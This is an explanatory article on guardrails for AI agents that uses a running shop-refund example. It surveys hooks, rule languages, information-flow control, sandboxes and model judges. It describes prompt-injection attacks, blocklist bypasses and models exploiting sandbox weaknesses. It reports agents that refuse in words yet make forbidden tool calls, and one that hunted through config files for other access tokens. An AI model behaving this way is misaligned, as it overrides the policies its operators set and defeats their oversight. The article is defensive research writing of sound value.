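# Programmable guardrails for AI agents, the risks they miss, and users' trust

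## What is a programmable guardrail, and where does it act?

A programmable guardrail is a limit that a developer or user sets in advance on what an AI agent may do. Something other than the agent's own model enforces it. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email, move money or delete a file. The guardrail can be enforced by ordinary code (a rule-based guardrail), by a second model that decides whether content or actions are allowed (a model judge), or by a person who approves actions before they happen.

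Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle its customer-service chat. The agent's four tools check a customer's identity, look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The owners require the agent to verify the customer's identity first, refund only that customer's orders, and get a staff member's approval for any refund above $50. These requirements form a policy. The $50 limit comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon study of agent benchmarks. They point out that the shop loses money whether such a rule is broken by an attacker or by an agent making an honest mistake.

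### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, supplies its instructions and tools and carries out the actions specified in that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a customer writes to the shop about a broken kettle that cost $80.

1. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
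2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it asks for the identity check and passes along the customer's details.
3. The harness reads the request, runs the function and collects the result.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model proposes the next call, first the order lookup and then the refund. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the customer instead of another request.

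In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and notes that a single conversation turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. People don't review calls at that pace, which is one reason to automate the checking.

Between steps 2 and 3, the refund is only a request, and the harness can still block it. But for a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run the call. The developer's harness usually receives the call only when the result is already there, so a check in the shop's code comes too late to stop it.

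### Where a check can sit, and what it can decide

The loop offers five places for a check.

| Point in the loop | What the check examines | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message, before the model reads it | Mask a card number that the customer typed |
| Retrieved content | Documents that the harness fetches as background | Leave out a help page from an unknown source |
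| Proposed tool call | The function and its arguments, before anything runs | Hold an $80 refund for staff |
| Tool result | What the function returned, before the model reads it | Flag an order note that contains orders to the agent |
| Final output | The reply, before the customer sees it | Remove another customer's address |

Vendors classify guardrails differently. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input, retrieval, execution and output rails, plus dialog rails that steer a conversation over several turns. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* lists input, output and tool guardrails, and treats human approval as a separate control.

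At any of these points, a check can allow, block or change what passes, or ask a person. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes how to do all four with a proposed tool call. A hook is a function that the developer writes and the harness runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. It can return "allow", "deny" or "ask", and it can rewrite the call's arguments. One sample hook redirects every file the agent writes into a separate directory. A hook can also return "defer", which ends the turn so the application can take up the call later. If several hooks return different answers, the strictest one applies.

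In the shop, the check allows a $30 refund on the customer's own order but blocks one on a stranger's order. If the agent asks to refund $45 on an item that cost $40, the check can lower the amount. The kettle refund waits for a member of staff. In OpenAI's version, the harness records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns a saved state. The same run resumes from that state once someone has approved or rejected the call.

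A guardrail's position limits what it can prevent. A check on the final reply can stop the agent from telling the customer about a wrong refund, but by then the agent has already sent the money. The problem is worse when several agents pass work along a chain. OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent and its output guardrails only for the one that gives the final answer, so neither checks a refund issued by an agent in the middle. OpenAI attaches tool guardrails to the tool itself, so they run every time an agent calls it. For this reason, the company advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

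### Prompts, training and outside checks

People use "guardrail" to mean an instruction in the prompt, a behavior the model learned in training, or a check outside the model. The first two affect what the agent is likely to propose, but only the outside check can stop a proposed action from taking effect.

The shop could write "never refund more than $50 without approval" into the agent's instructions. Hong and colleagues measured how well that works on three benchmarks, in which agents served customers, assisted drivers in a car and managed medical records. When the rules were only in the prompt, 20% to 78% of tasks included a violation of a rule that code could have enforced. In one benchmark, an airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the prompt forbade it but the tool didn't block it. Stronger models break fewer rules. On the customer-service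 benchmark, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and newer models may do better. But a shop that processes thousands of refunds can't tell from the prompt which ones the remaining violations will affect.

Training changes the model itself, but much of it teaches the model to refuse in words. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a frontier model in a pharmaceutical scenario that said it had to follow data protection protocols. In the same response, it called functions to query clinical data and export a regulatory document, with forbidden parameters. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested how often models refuse in chat but still act, using 2,304 prompts and five models. In the worst cases, models made the tool call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker in four of the five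 models when they had to choose an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so its weakening cannot be the whole explanation.

There is some evidence, however, that refusals learned in text can carry over to actions in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot that fine-tuned several small models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals, and on 80 harmless exchanges. Three combinations of model and training recipe then made fewer harmful tool calls and kept their ordinary behaviour. Others came out worse, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on harmless requests too. Each setting was run only once, so this evidence is thin, and a developer would have to test for the effect each time.

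An outside check, by contrast, runs before the action and can block it. Whatever the model writes, the harness calls the refund function only after the check returns "allow". If a customer talks the model into requesting an $80 refund, the $50 limit in the code still applies.

A check that runs regardless of what the model chooses can still be wrong or incomplete. The owners may have written the wrong rule, a model judge may misread the case, and a check on the refund tool will not catch an agent that promises the customer $80 by email. A guardrail may also cover fewer tools than it appears to. Bolin explains that the Codex prompt describes the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. That sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from other suppliers have to include their own guardrails.

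### From chatbot dialogue to actions

The phrase "programmable guardrails" comes from chatbot development. NVIDIA released its NeMo Guardrails toolkit as open source on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). In its launch post, NVIDIA defined guardrails as "programmable constraints or rules" between a user and a language model. The concerns at the time were that chatbots would wander off topic, make up facts or follow manipulative messages.

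In *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper behind the toolkit, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) contrast these programmable rails with "embedded" ones, which are trained into a model and which users cannot easily change afterwards. Developers write programmable rails in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python-like structure. A Colang script consists mostly of flows, which are short outlines of how a stretch of dialogue should go. For example, a flow might specify that when a user asks about politics, the bot replies that it cannot answer.

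The toolkit applies a flow in three stages. First, a language model reduces the user's message to a canonical form, a short standard paraphrase such as "ask about politics". The toolkit then looks for a matching flow and takes the next step from it; if none matches, the model decides what to do. Finally, the model writes the reply. Because the process relies on a model even when the developer has written an explicit rule, a message that the model paraphrases wrongly can miss its flow. The three chained calls took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary reply. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety. They also used terms more loosely than later work does, and described text in the prompt as the most common way to add a programmable rail.

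Early rails mostly checked language. The 2023 toolkit had "execution rails", which could run any Python function, but the ready-made ones looked for unsupported facts, inconsistent answers and harmful text. NVIDIA now describes execution rails as controls on tool calls, their arguments and their results, although input and output rails remain the most common. *Mind the GAP* explains the change of focus: a reader or a filter can discard harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it executes. The shop, for example, may never recover a refund sent to a thief's card.

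### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes how the company automated approvals in its coding agent, lists four causes of dangerous actions.

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. One agent in Anthropic's incident log hit an authentication error and began to search configuration files for other access tokens. The shop's agent might refund a customer's last three orders after a complaint about one.
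- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what its action will touch. It might take a shared resource for a test copy, or refund the wrong one of two customers with the same name.
- Prompt injection: someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. A customer could write in an order note that the agent should email the full order history to an outside address.
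- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, no later than June 2026, that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

All four can lead to an unauthorized action, meaning one outside what the user allowed, whether or not it causes harm. Anthropic's answer in each case is to block the action. The $50 limit puts the $80 refund on hold no matter why the agent proposed it.

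The cause affects how hard the action is to recognise. An overeager agent shows no hostile intent, and its steps look like sensible problem-solving unless one checks whether anyone authorised them. Injected instructions come from outside, so a check on tool results may catch them early. Anthropic therefore uses two checks. The first scans tool results and attaches a warning to suspicious ones before the agent reads them. The second decides whether to allow the calls the agent then proposes.

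### Miss rate and false-block rate

A guardrail can make two kinds of errors. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of forbidden actions that it lets through. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it stops.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, of which 50 break the policy and 950 do not. The guardrail lets 5 of the 50 through and stops 19 of the 950:

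- miss rate = 5 / 50 = 10%
- false-block rate = 19 / 950 = 2%

Although the guardrail wrongly blocked only 2% of legitimate refunds, these made up 19 of the 64 refunds it stopped, or nearly a third. Acceptable actions usually far outnumber forbidden ones, so even a low false-block rate can fill a queue with legitimate requests.

Either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse. A guardrail that blocks every refund has a miss rate of zero but is useless to the shop, so a buyer learns very little from one rate alone. Anthropic published both for the model judge in Claude Code, which missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The miss rate is less certain because it is based on only about nine missed actions, so a few more or fewer would change it considerably.

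## How are constraints written as rules that software enforces?

To write a rule-based guardrail, a developer must turn a plain-language requirement into conditions that code can check. Which requirements can be written this way depends on which facts the code can access: the arguments of the agent's current call, the company's records, the agent's earlier calls, or the origin of the data in the current call.

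Suppose the online shop puts three rules on its refund tool: the identity rule and the $50 approval rule from its existing policy, plus a daily cap of $200 in refunds per customer. The check that runs before every refund could look like this:

```
if the customer has not passed the identity check:  block
if refunded_today + amount > 200:                   block
if amount > 50 and staff have not approved:         hold for staff
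otherwise:                                          allow
```

One customer then asks for four refunds on the same day.

| Proposed refund | Identity check passed? | Refunded so far | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | No | $0 | $40 | Block |
| $40 | Yes | $0 | $40 | Allow |
| $60 | Yes | $40 | $100 | Hold, then allow once staff approve |
| $120 | Yes | $100 | $220 | Block |

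The $120 refund also exceeds $50, but the code checks the daily cap before requesting staff approval, so staff don't spend time approving a refund that the cap would block anyway.

The approval rule needs only the amount in the call. The identity rule depends on what happened earlier in the conversation, and the daily cap needs a running total. Proposed rule languages differ mainly in which of these facts they can use and what happens to a call that no rule covers.

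### Arguments and stored records

Most business software already checks its inputs, and the same approach works for agents. In what Hong and colleagues call API validation, code looks up a ticket and confirms that it belongs to the user before an airline's cancellation tool runs. They list three other checks with similarly low overhead. A schema constraint rejects any model output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user. A user confirmation is a prompt that code shows to the user, so the agent cannot skip it. A response template shows a fixed summary after a cancellation instead of one written by the model.

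Such a check is reliable only if the facts it compares are correct. In the original airline benchmark, the cancellation tool took only a ticket number. Hong and colleagues added the user's ID as a second argument and compared it with the ticket owner's ID. If the agent fills in the user's ID, a customer could mislead it into supplying the owner's ID, and the call would pass. A business can avoid this by taking the customer's ID from the verified session, which the model cannot edit.

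Even when the facts are accurate, the check covers only what the records contain. A $45 refund to a verified customer for a working kettle passes all three of the shop's rules, because no record shows whether the kettle is broken.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, enforcement

A company with dozens of tools needs its checks in one place, in a form that people can review. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing them. Each rule has three parts: a trigger, such as a money transfer; the conditions to test when the trigger occurs; and an enforcement, which is what the software does if all the conditions hold.

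In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule fires before any transfer and tests whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family. If so, the software asks the user to confirm. The money for the son goes through at once, while a transfer to a colleague called Bob waits. The shop's approval rule would take five lines in the same language:

```
rule @large_refund
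trigger refund
check amount_above_50
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The developer also has to write `amount_above_50` as a short Python function and make sure that staff, not the customer, answer the prompt. Instead of asking a person, a rule can stop the agent, run an action the developer chose beforehand, or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination returns the decision to a model, so the guardrail is no longer purely rule-based.

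Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. For a coding agent, they took 750 risky requests in 25 categories and wrote a rule for each category. The agent tried to run code in response to 422 of the requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without the 58 programs in two categories where the agent had written harmless code, which is in line with the paper's figure of "over 90%". Coverage was uneven, and the rules flagged only three of the 25 programs in the category for side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged another 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

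With the rules, a household robot carried out no hazardous instructions, down from as many as 79% in a category, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. The rules also kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight test scenarios. The checks added about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, which otherwise took around 25 seconds per task.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules knowing which categories of risk the tests contained. AgentSpec lets a call proceed when no rule fires, so a danger that nobody listed gets through. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead, its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Others were too broad, such as a rule against careless pouring that banned the robot from pouring at all, even to water a houseplant.

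### Progent: permissions for one task

One approach is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. Security engineers call this least privilege, because the agent gets only the access its task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) implements it with rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. The software checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

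A list that suits one task rarely suits the next. An agent needs the email tool to send Alice an update, but if its task is to summarise unread mail, the same tool gives an attacker a way to steal the inbox. Progent therefore has a model write a fresh policy from each request and propose changes as the agent learns more. The authors follow one task through this process:

1. A user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice requests. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
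2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes to add tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to restrict posts to that name. This narrows the policy and takes effect at once.
4. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the instruction fools the policy model, adding the email tool would widen the policy, so it needs approval too.

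Code decides which changes count as narrowing. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If no such call exists, the change is safe to apply. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can therefore influence the proposals, but cannot add a permission unless the approver accepts it.

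Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in its data. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the software automatically approved every change that widened the policy, which the researchers chose as a worst case. The low figures therefore measure how well GPT-4o writes policies, because the solver's guarantee doesn't apply when every widening is approved. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed review.

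Some attacks stay within the agent's permissions. If the task is to buy a kettle, a seller can plant text that steers the agent towards its own product, and the purchase looks like any other. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

Progent's conditions also refer only to the arguments of the current call. They can express the shop's approval rule directly, but they can express the identity rule and the daily cap only if something rewrites the policy after every step, for instance by lowering the maximum refund to $100 once the customer has received $100. If a model rewrites the policy, it also has to calculate the new limit.

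### Agent-C: the order of calls

To enforce a rule about the order of an agent's actions, software needs a record of what the agent has already done. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, a system that stores the inputs and outputs of each call together with the relevant state of the tools. Developers write rules with terms such as "before" and "after", and an SMT solver tests whether the next call would break one of them.

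Their identity rule for a retail agent shows how much detail an apparently simple requirement needs. The agent may open an order only if it has looked up the user by email, the lookup succeeded, the order exists, and that user owns the order. Without the last condition, a customer could verify her own identity and then read someone else's order.

Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing the call. With open-weight models, software can steer the choice of each token, the small unit of text that a model produces, so Agent-C can reject a single function name or argument and have the model write another. Commercial providers do not give enough access to their models for this, so Agent-C asks those models for a whole new call.

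In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The retailer's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its prompt contained the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. Across the retail and airline tests, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. It also raised task completion by about four percentage points for each. Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent also followed the policy, so part of that gain may reflect fewer violations.

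A score of 100% means the agent obeyed the formal rules, which can differ from the policy people had in mind. The paper's refund rule accepts the original payment method or any method whose name contains "gift_card". The authors call this a faithful translation, but the policy requires an existing gift card. An attacker's gift card would pass unless the refund tool or another rule also checks the customer's account.

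### LeanGuard: policies with machine-checked proofs

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. In the paper's opening example, planted text directs a retail agent to send the price difference from an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The policy blocks the tool call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.

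A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids. The software allows a call exactly when all of the following hold:

- at least one permit covers the call
- the call meets every requirement that applies
- no forbid applies
- every rule ran without an error.

The condition on errors keeps missing data from letting a forbidden call through. Suppose the shop blocks refunds on sale items and an order record lacks the field that marks them. A carelessly written rule would allow the refund because the record has no sale mark. LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error and denies the call.

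Rules can also refer to the past. A developer can require that something happened immediately before, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held since some event. Each requirement can apply to a particular customer, order or period, so the shop's identity rule becomes "this customer passed the identity check at least once in this conversation".

The record of past calls also has to account for calls whose outcome is unknown. In the refund trace, suppose staff approve the $60 refund and the payment service then times out, so nobody knows whether the money left. A total that counts only confirmed refunds still stands at $40, and the agent may try again. LeanGuard records a reservation before the tool runs and keeps it while the outcome is unknown, so the $60 still counts towards the cap and the software does not automatically retry the refund.

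Waiting for approval creates a similar problem. While the $60 refund waits, the customer could receive three $50 refunds that don't need staff approval, bringing the total to $190. If the software then paid the $60 based on an earlier check, the total would be $250. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact call and to the state of the records at that moment, so the old approval would no longer count.

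Sankar and colleagues proved that their software allows a call exactly when the call and its history satisfy the formal meaning of the policy. People must still ensure that the connection to the company's database reports the facts correctly, that every call that matters passes through the check, and that the policy expresses what its owners want. For the customer-service tests, a language model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean.

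An evaluation of LeanGuard ran five small Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for retail, airline and telecom agents. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, compared with none when it was in place. Task completion was 72.7% without the guardrail and 68.9% when a blocked agent was told only that its call had not run. When the agent was also given the rule it had broken and a hint, completion was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded result. The hints also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same mistake less often.

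Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the one it blocked. When the researchers ran this search on their logs, it found a provably permitted correction for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. No agent has yet received such a correction during a live task.

A second test, on a prompt-injection benchmark called DTap, shows that a strict policy can block legitimate work. The policy let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user's own message carried the harmful instruction, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most tasks required changes to records. In telecom, where legitimate tasks required no changes, completion stayed at 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1%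 to 2.4%. The policy had less effect on attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, these still succeeded in 30.2% of cases, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard.

### CaMeL and FIDES: where the data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the data moves, so code can check where the data came from. For example, a shop's agent should probably email an order history to an address the customer typed, but if the address came from an order note, someone may be trying to steal the history.

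*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of a trusted request and an untrusted order note is untrusted, and a message that includes a secret address is secret. The developer labels the sources and writes rules such as "never send secret data to an outside address" or "never let untrusted data choose the recipient of a refund".

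Untrusted data is difficult to track through a language model, because anything the model writes may depend on everything it has read. Once the agent reads one untrusted order note, strict tracking has to label all its later calls untrusted, and the rules may then block legitimate work. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this with the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the task without seeing untrusted text, and another, which has no tools, reads that text and extracts what the plan needs.

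CaMeL's planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Before each tool call, software checks where the data came from and whether the policy allows that use. If an order note contains an instruction to email a stranger, the instruction cannot add a step to the plan. If the plan takes an email address from the note, the address stays labeled untrusted, and the check can block the email.

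*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features, such as types that can change while the program runs, that make a plan hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information can go. Information can also leak without being copied. If an agent sends a public message only when a secret record contains a certain diagnosis, the message reveals the diagnosis even though it contains no secret data. The FIDES paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), therefore claims to enforce "explicit secrecy", which concerns data that the agent actually passes on.

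FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely. It completed fewer than unprotected agents did, but its developers call the difference modest. Shi and colleagues, who developed a competing system called Progent, object that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent and that FIDES requires them to label every data source in advance. Labels also do little to stop an agent that does more than it was asked to, even without an attack. For example, the shop's agent may use only trusted data and still refund three orders after a complaint about one.

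### Scoped credentials and sandboxes

All these rules work only if the call passes through the check, whereas limits in the environment apply even when it doesn't. One such limit is a scoped credential, a key or login that permits only certain operations on certain data. The shop could give its agent a database login that can read orders but not change them, and a payment key that can issue refunds but not transfer money elsewhere. The payment service would then reject such a transfer even if the refund check had a bug.

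An agent can also keep a permission after it no longer needs it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a system that issues temporary permission tokens and revokes each one when its subtask ends. In the shop, the agent would lose the right to issue a refund once it had dealt with the kettle.

Credentials are usually too coarse to show whether a permitted action makes sense. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to shut down cloud servers, misreads the situation and picks a critical database. The command is valid, and the agent is allowed to issue it. The paper argues for also checking the action against the true state of the system, as the shop's rules do with the refund total.

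Sandboxes restrict an agent regardless of which command it uses, but they differ in where they draw the boundary. Rashidi describes one for browser agents that controls requests to websites instead of individual clicks, since any lasting change has to pass through such a request. Another sandbox groups an agent's actions so that the software can undo them together. In its developers' own tests, it intercepted every high-risk command and reversed every failed group.

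The sandbox itself can have flaws. In 2024, developers patched a bug in runc, a program many sandboxes use, that had let a program inside a container reach the host machine's files. Researchers on another project in Rashidi's survey deliberately built known weaknesses into containers and showed that capable frontier models could find and exploit them. Even a sandbox without flaws can leak data through channels it is meant to allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if email is permitted, an injected instruction can make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

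Lists of forbidden commands are a much weaker barrier, because a shell offers many ways to delete a file and blocking the usual command leaves the others available. ShellSieve, an automated test that Rashidi describes, used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tried each bypass in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed.

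### How much of a policy fits into rules?

According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and none addresses errors in writing the policy. Hong and colleagues looked at the earlier problem of whether anyone has stated the requirements in a form that code or a person could verify.

A review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents found that 61% gave the agent no requirements at all, and 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Together, 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Only seven benchmarks did, and five were unclear. One well-known benchmark, AgentHarm, expects an agent to refuse to forge a passport but never instructs it to put safety above the user's request. Another has conflicting correct answers that no rule could satisfy: in one task the agent should refuse to judge whether a sales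 lead is qualified, and in the next it should answer a nearly identical question. The review covered research benchmarks, so the 85% may not hold for the requirements companies write.

In the second study, Hong and colleagues examined how much of a clear policy can be enforced by code. They went through the policies of three benchmarks sentence by sentence and removed statements that did not constrain the agent.

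| Agent | Requirements that rules can enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (τ²-bench) | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| In-car assistant (CAR-bench) | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

The simple checks on arguments, formats, confirmations and replies were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). The other five, all from the medical policy, needed rules about order or information flow. The medical benchmark had no security policy, so the researchers had language models write one. In the two policies that people wrote, 86% of the requirements are enforceable.

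These policies may be unusual in having few rules about the order of steps. In the LeanGuard tests, which also covered retail and telecom, about a quarter of the 1,702 blocked calls came too early, mostly before the agent had identified the customer or read the record. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own accounted for 164 of these 411 calls. Developers can often turn a rule about the order of steps into a simple check by recording that the earlier step happened. If the identity tool sets a "verified" mark in the session, the refund tool only needs to read it.

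The requirements left outside the rules mostly involved language and judgement, such as keeping a neutral tone, inventing no facts, following a conversational procedure, or recognising what a customer means. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but it would then also block it for a customer who asks for "some money back for the delay".

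The third study, which reported the violation rates for prompt-only rules, also measured whether agents completed fewer tasks when their tools enforced the policy too.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Completion, prompt only | Completion, rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
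| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

Once code enforces the rules, the violation rate necessarily falls to zero. The highest rate Hong and colleagues report, 78%, was with manipulative users and a medical agent that had two general-purpose tools for web requests. When the researchers replaced these tools with eight specific ones, the rate fell to 62% before they had added any rules. With ordinary users, the same change cut the rate from 39% to 23%.

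These rates include attempts that may have done no damage. In the airline and medical tests, Hong and colleagues also counted a task as unsafe if the agent could not supply the information that a check needed. Sankar and colleagues counted only forbidden calls that ran and changed records, and found them in 28 unguarded conversations, about 2% of the total. The two studies also used different models and tasks, but the narrower measure is more useful to a company that wants to estimate its losses.

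Completion rose in every comparison, though the airline results rest on 50 tasks and could be due to chance. The in-car assistant's gain is statistically significant, as is the medical agent's gain over the version with the same eight tools, but not its gain over the version with two. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message gives the agent a chance to correct itself before it finishes with a wrong result. The LeanGuard tests partly support this, since agents given an explanation did better than those given a bare refusal, but no better than unguarded agents. These results suggest that precise rules with useful error messages do little to reduce completion, while a policy that blocks necessary actions can make the agent nearly useless, as the read-only test on DTap showed.

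### From business agents to general-purpose ones

All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole test agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools. Hong and colleagues found no such rules in the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents. The 74% figure is therefore not a direct estimate for a coding assistant or an agent that controls a whole computer.

Rules are hard to write in advance because the right limits change with each request. Deleting a folder, for example, may be necessary for one task but disastrous in another. Progent's results are the best evidence here that rules can adapt to the task, because AgentDojo's assistants move between email, banking and travel. Hong and colleagues object that having a model write a policy for each request brings back the unreliability that rules were supposed to remove. Progent's results partly support this objection, since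 a few attacks succeeded when GPT-4o wrote the policies and no person reviewed them. The remaining risk was small, however, and it is smaller still with an agent that resists attacks by itself. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Some tools are harder to write rules for than others. A refund tool takes an order and an amount, and code can compare both with a limit. A shell takes a line of text that can do almost anything on the machine. LeanGuard cannot determine what such a command will change, so it blocks the command. In its attack tests on DTap, 13% of blocked calls used tools of this kind. Blocking these commands is acceptable for a bank's service agent but would prevent a coding agent from doing most of its work. Progent does not cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, whose calls contain a position rather than a named action.

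A developer can narrow the tools, as Hong and colleagues did with the medical agent, but each narrower tool limits what a general-purpose agent can do. If the tools stay broad, the environment has to impose the limits. The developers of YoloFS, another system in Rashidi's survey, reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Their file system instead stages the agent's changes and keeps snapshots, so a person can inspect the result and restore what was lost. This works for files on the user's own machine, but it cannot recall an email or a payment the agent has already sent.

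## How does a second model judge whether an action is allowed?

Suppose the shop's owners add a requirement to their policy that the agent must not share confidential material by email. Code can compare the recipient with a list of addresses and search the text for card numbers. It cannot recognise that "our supplier charges $22 for this kettle" reveals a purchase price, or that the same sentence is acceptable in an email to the shop's accountant. Applying the requirement means understanding the email, the recipient's role and what the shop considers confidential. A model judge assesses these so that a person doesn't have to check every email.

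Before each tool call, the harness sends the judge a policy written in ordinary language, the proposed call and background such as the user's request. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the call's full arguments, a description of the tool and notes on its effects. If the judge's answer is unreadable or arrives too late, the harness blocks the call.

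### From content filters to judges of actions

The first guard models filtered content. Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues introduced in 2023, classifies a person's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Qwen3Guard, from 2025, also rates prompts and responses, using a fixed list of unsafe content categories. Such a list does little to stop an unapproved refund, because the text of a refund call contains nothing offensive.

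Later models assess what an agent does. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes several, including GuardAgent, which runs code to check an agent's behaviour against safety requirements, and ToolSafe, which gives the agent feedback before a proposed action runs. *OSGuard* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its judge receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The "unrelated" label stops a click that looks harmless but has nothing to do with the task.

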